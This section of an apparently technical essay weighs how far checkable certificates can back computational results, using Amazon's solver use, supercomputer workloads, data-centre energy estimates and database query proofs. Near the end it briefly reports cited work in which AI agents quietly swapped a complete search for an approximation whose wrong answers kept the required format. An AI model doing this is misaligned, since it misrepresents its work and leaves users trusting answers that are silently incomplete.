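Amazon publishes the largest counts of solver use. Its cloud customers write policies that specify who may read or change their data. A program called Zelkova translates questions about these policies into logic and passes them to SMT solvers. If the question is whether a stranger can read a file, a request that the policy would allow is an existence witness for a yes, but a no needs a refutation.

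Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* puts Amazon's SAT and SMT solver calls at more than a billion a day. These range from policy checks that customers wait for to questions about code and hardware that solvers can barely handle. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* gives a 2026 figure of billions of automated-reasoning queries a day. Neither figure measures how many answers came with a proof that a separate program checked.

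Solver queries are still a tiny share of Amazon's calls. The system that decides whether to allow each request handled 1.2 billion calls per second in June 2025, up from about 400 million in 2021, according to IT Brew's *How AWS IAM stays busy behind the scenes* (2025). That is about 100 trillion calls a day, so even ten billion solver queries a day would be only one for every 10,000 calls.

A certificate for each access decision would save little, because applying a policy to one request is already quick. Amazon instead proved the decision program correct, so one proof covers every later call. Amazon Science reports that the company also compared the program with quadrillions of real decisions. This approach suits programs that handle many easy queries, and certificates are better for solvers with fewer, harder ones.

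Comparable counts for linear and integer programming are hard to find. Companies use these methods to schedule crews, deliveries and power stations, but they mostly run the solvers privately.

### Machine time

Supercomputing centres do publish how they divide their time. On ARCHER2, Herr found the following shares for 2021 to 2025:

| Field | Share of computing time |
|---|---|
| Materials science | 42% |
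| Fluid dynamics | 17% |
| Climate science | 10% |
| Biomolecular modelling | 6% |
| Plasma physics | 4% |
| Geophysics and seismology | 3% |
| Combustion | 3% |
| Ocean science | 2% |

Nearly all of this is simulation. VASP, which models materials at the atomic scale, accounted for almost 23% of the computing time, and the top ten programs accounted for 56%. The pattern also appears outside Britain. Austin, Bhimji and colleagues (2020), in *NERSC-10 Workload Analysis*, found that VASP accounted for 19.8% of the computing time at a large US centre in 2018, and that ten programs accounted for half.

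With this concentration, a good certificate for one method could cover a large share of a machine's time. VASP's main method computes how electrons are arranged in a material. A checker can substitute the result back into the method's equations, but a small residual does not by itself bound the error. Even a rigorous bound would not establish how well those equations, which are approximations, describe the real material.

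Machine-learning packages used less than 0.3% of the US centre's time in 2017. Commercial data centres, which do far more computing than academic supercomputers, now have a very different workload. Electricity is a rough proxy for their machine time. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and will use 950 in 2030. The charts of Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, show use by AI-optimised data centres tripling over that period while conventional use grows by 40%. For both to be true, AI-optimised centres must have used about 169 TWh in 2025:

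3 × 169 + 1.4 × (485 − 169) ≈ 950

That is 35% of the 2025 total, and it would rise to just over half by 2030.

Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* reports a lower estimate from the research firm Gartner, roughly 20% in 2025 and 31% in 2026. The two estimates may be consistent, because Gartner's covers only the servers, not their cooling. Servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and 60% of 35% is 21%.

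A third estimate starts from chip sales. Epoch AI calculates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead. Running at full power all year, they would use 263 TWh. Actual use is probably lower, since chips are not always busy and some were not yet installed.

None of these estimates separates training from running models, and AI hardware can also do other work. Neural networks probably used between a fifth and a third of data-centre electricity in 2025, and their share seems to be growing quickly.

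### Four classes of workload

The table sorts common workloads by the cheapest kind of evidence that can support their answers:

| Evidence | Typical workloads | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| The answer itself or a natural certificate | Sorting, searching, shortest routes, workable schedules, factoring, lossless compression | Usually a single pass over the input, answer and certificate |
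| A proof from a solver | Optimal schedules, circuit comparison, software verification, access policies, conflicts between software packages | Replays the proof, sometimes for longer than the solver ran |
| An error bound | Systems of equations, short simulations, approximate optima | Confirms that the true value lies within a stated distance |
| A proof of execution | Long simulations, training and running neural networks, many database reports | Confirms that a particular program produced the answer |

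Sorting shows how little computation checking can take in the first class. If a program sorts 40, 10, 30 into 10, 30, 40, it can also output the numbers' original positions, 2, 3, 1. The checker looks up each number at its stated position, confirms that no position occurs twice, and checks that the numbers are in order. For a million numbers, sorting by comparison takes about 20 comparisons per number, while checking the order takes one. For lossless compression, the checker unpacks the file and compares the result with the original.

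Whether a result has an easily checked certificate depends on the claim as well as the workload. Anyone can check that a timetable puts no teacher in two rooms at once, but checking that no timetable needs fewer rooms usually requires a solver's proof. Similarly, unpacking a compressed file proves that nothing is missing, but it doesn't prove that the file is as small as possible.

For short computations in the last class, rerunning the program is simpler than proving its execution, which can take thousands of times as long as the run.

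### Database queries

Database queries fall into several classes because checking an answer means checking both that every row returned belongs in it and that no row is missing.

Suppose a company stores a billion orders with a cloud provider and asks for all orders between $1,000 and $2,000. Before uploading the table, the company hashes the rows, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one short code remains, and keeps only that code. Provers use the same method to commit to their polynomials. The provider can prove that a returned row is in the table by sending about 30 other codes with it, which the company uses to recompute the final code. The company then checks that the amount is in range. But these checks don't detect whether the provider has left out an order, because they only cover the rows it returns.

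Sorting the table by amount before hashing solves this problem. Say the orders around the range are as follows:

$880, $1,040, $1,500, $2,200

The provider returns the middle two and adds the outer two as a certificate. The codes also show each row's place in the table, so the checker can confirm that the four rows are consecutive. Since $880 is too low and $2,200 is too high, no other order can be in the range. This works only if the whole table is sorted, so the company has to sort it, or check once that it is sorted, before computing the code. The company must also update its code whenever the table changes, or the provider could answer from an old copy.

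This method works only if the table's order matches the question. If the company asks for every order whose notes mention damage, the matching rows could be anywhere. Without a suitable index, the checker would have to read all billion rows, which amounts to rerunning the query. Counts and totals have the same problem, since a single missing row makes them wrong.

For some queries, even a single row of the result is hard to certify. A customer belongs in a list of customers with no unpaid bills only if the table of unpaid bills has no entry for that customer. If the table is sorted by customer number, two adjacent entries, one with a lower number and one with a higher number, prove that the entry is absent.

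Queries that combine many tables can be as hard as the search problems in earlier sections. For example, a table can list the six ordered pairs of different colours from red, green and blue. A query can then return every way to colour the vertices of a graph so that the colours at the ends of each edge form a pair in the table. Each row of the result is a valid colouring and is easy to check. An empty result means three colours are not enough, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate that proves this for every such graph.

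For queries without a suitable index or certificate, the provider can prove that it ran the query program on the whole table. Untrusted software is also likely to sacrifice completeness by skipping part of a search. Green and colleagues cite work in which AI agents replaced a complete search with an approximation, whose wrong answers still had the required format.

### Do certificates cover the important part?

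Machine time is a poor measure of a computation's importance. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* compares the IEA's estimate of 485 TWh for 2025 with another of 788 TWh that includes cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin miners try huge numbers of inputs to a hash function until one gives a small enough output, and anyone can check the winning input almost instantly. Few computations are so much harder to do than to check, but a large mining industry would not make certificates more useful to anyone else.

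The better argument for certificates is that they cover hard searches, where mistakes are harmful and a person can't detect them by looking at the answer. A solver that wrongly reports that no stranger can read a file may expose a customer's data, and one that wrongly reports that two circuits are equivalent may let a faulty chip into production. Green and colleagues add that checkable results make it safe to use solvers that AI agents wrote and nobody reviewed. Checking can be slow, however, as it was when VeriPB checked MaxSAT proofs.

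But mistakes in simulations can do just as much harm. Researchers at the University of Plymouth use ARCHER2 to model extreme waves so that engineers can design floating wind turbines that survive them. Underestimating a wave load could lead to a turbine being destroyed, and no certificate that is quick to check rules out that error. The claim that certificates cover the important part is therefore true of many hard search problems but not of practical computation in general.

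Experiments can sometimes check results that a certificate cannot. Herr notes that researchers run many simulations to find materials with useful properties, because simulating a material is cheaper than testing it. A laboratory can then test the most promising candidates. These tests expose false hits, but nobody is likely to test a good material that a simulation wrongly rejected.

Measuring by machine time also understates how much neural network output users can check. When a language model writes a Lean proof or finds the factors of a number, its answer has a short certificate even though the network's run does not. The share of AI output that users can check depends on what they ask for, which electricity figures don't measure.

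A more basic obstacle is that many programs have no precise specification. Green and colleagues give the example of a specialised operating system that an agent might write. The requirements are informal, so no checker could decide whether the result is correct. The same is true of a request for a clear summary or an attractive web page.

Parts of such systems can still have exact requirements. Amazon has proved the correctness of the software that keeps its customers' virtual machines apart, although the cloud service as a whole has no complete specification. According to Amazon Science, teams that have to write precise specifications often find simpler designs.

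Amazon found another way to handle missing specifications for access policies. Most customers will not write a formal description of who should have access, so Amazon's Access Analyzer uses the Zelkova solver to establish who has access under the existing policy. If it reports that anyone in a partner company can read a certain folder, only the customer can decide whether the policy should allow that.
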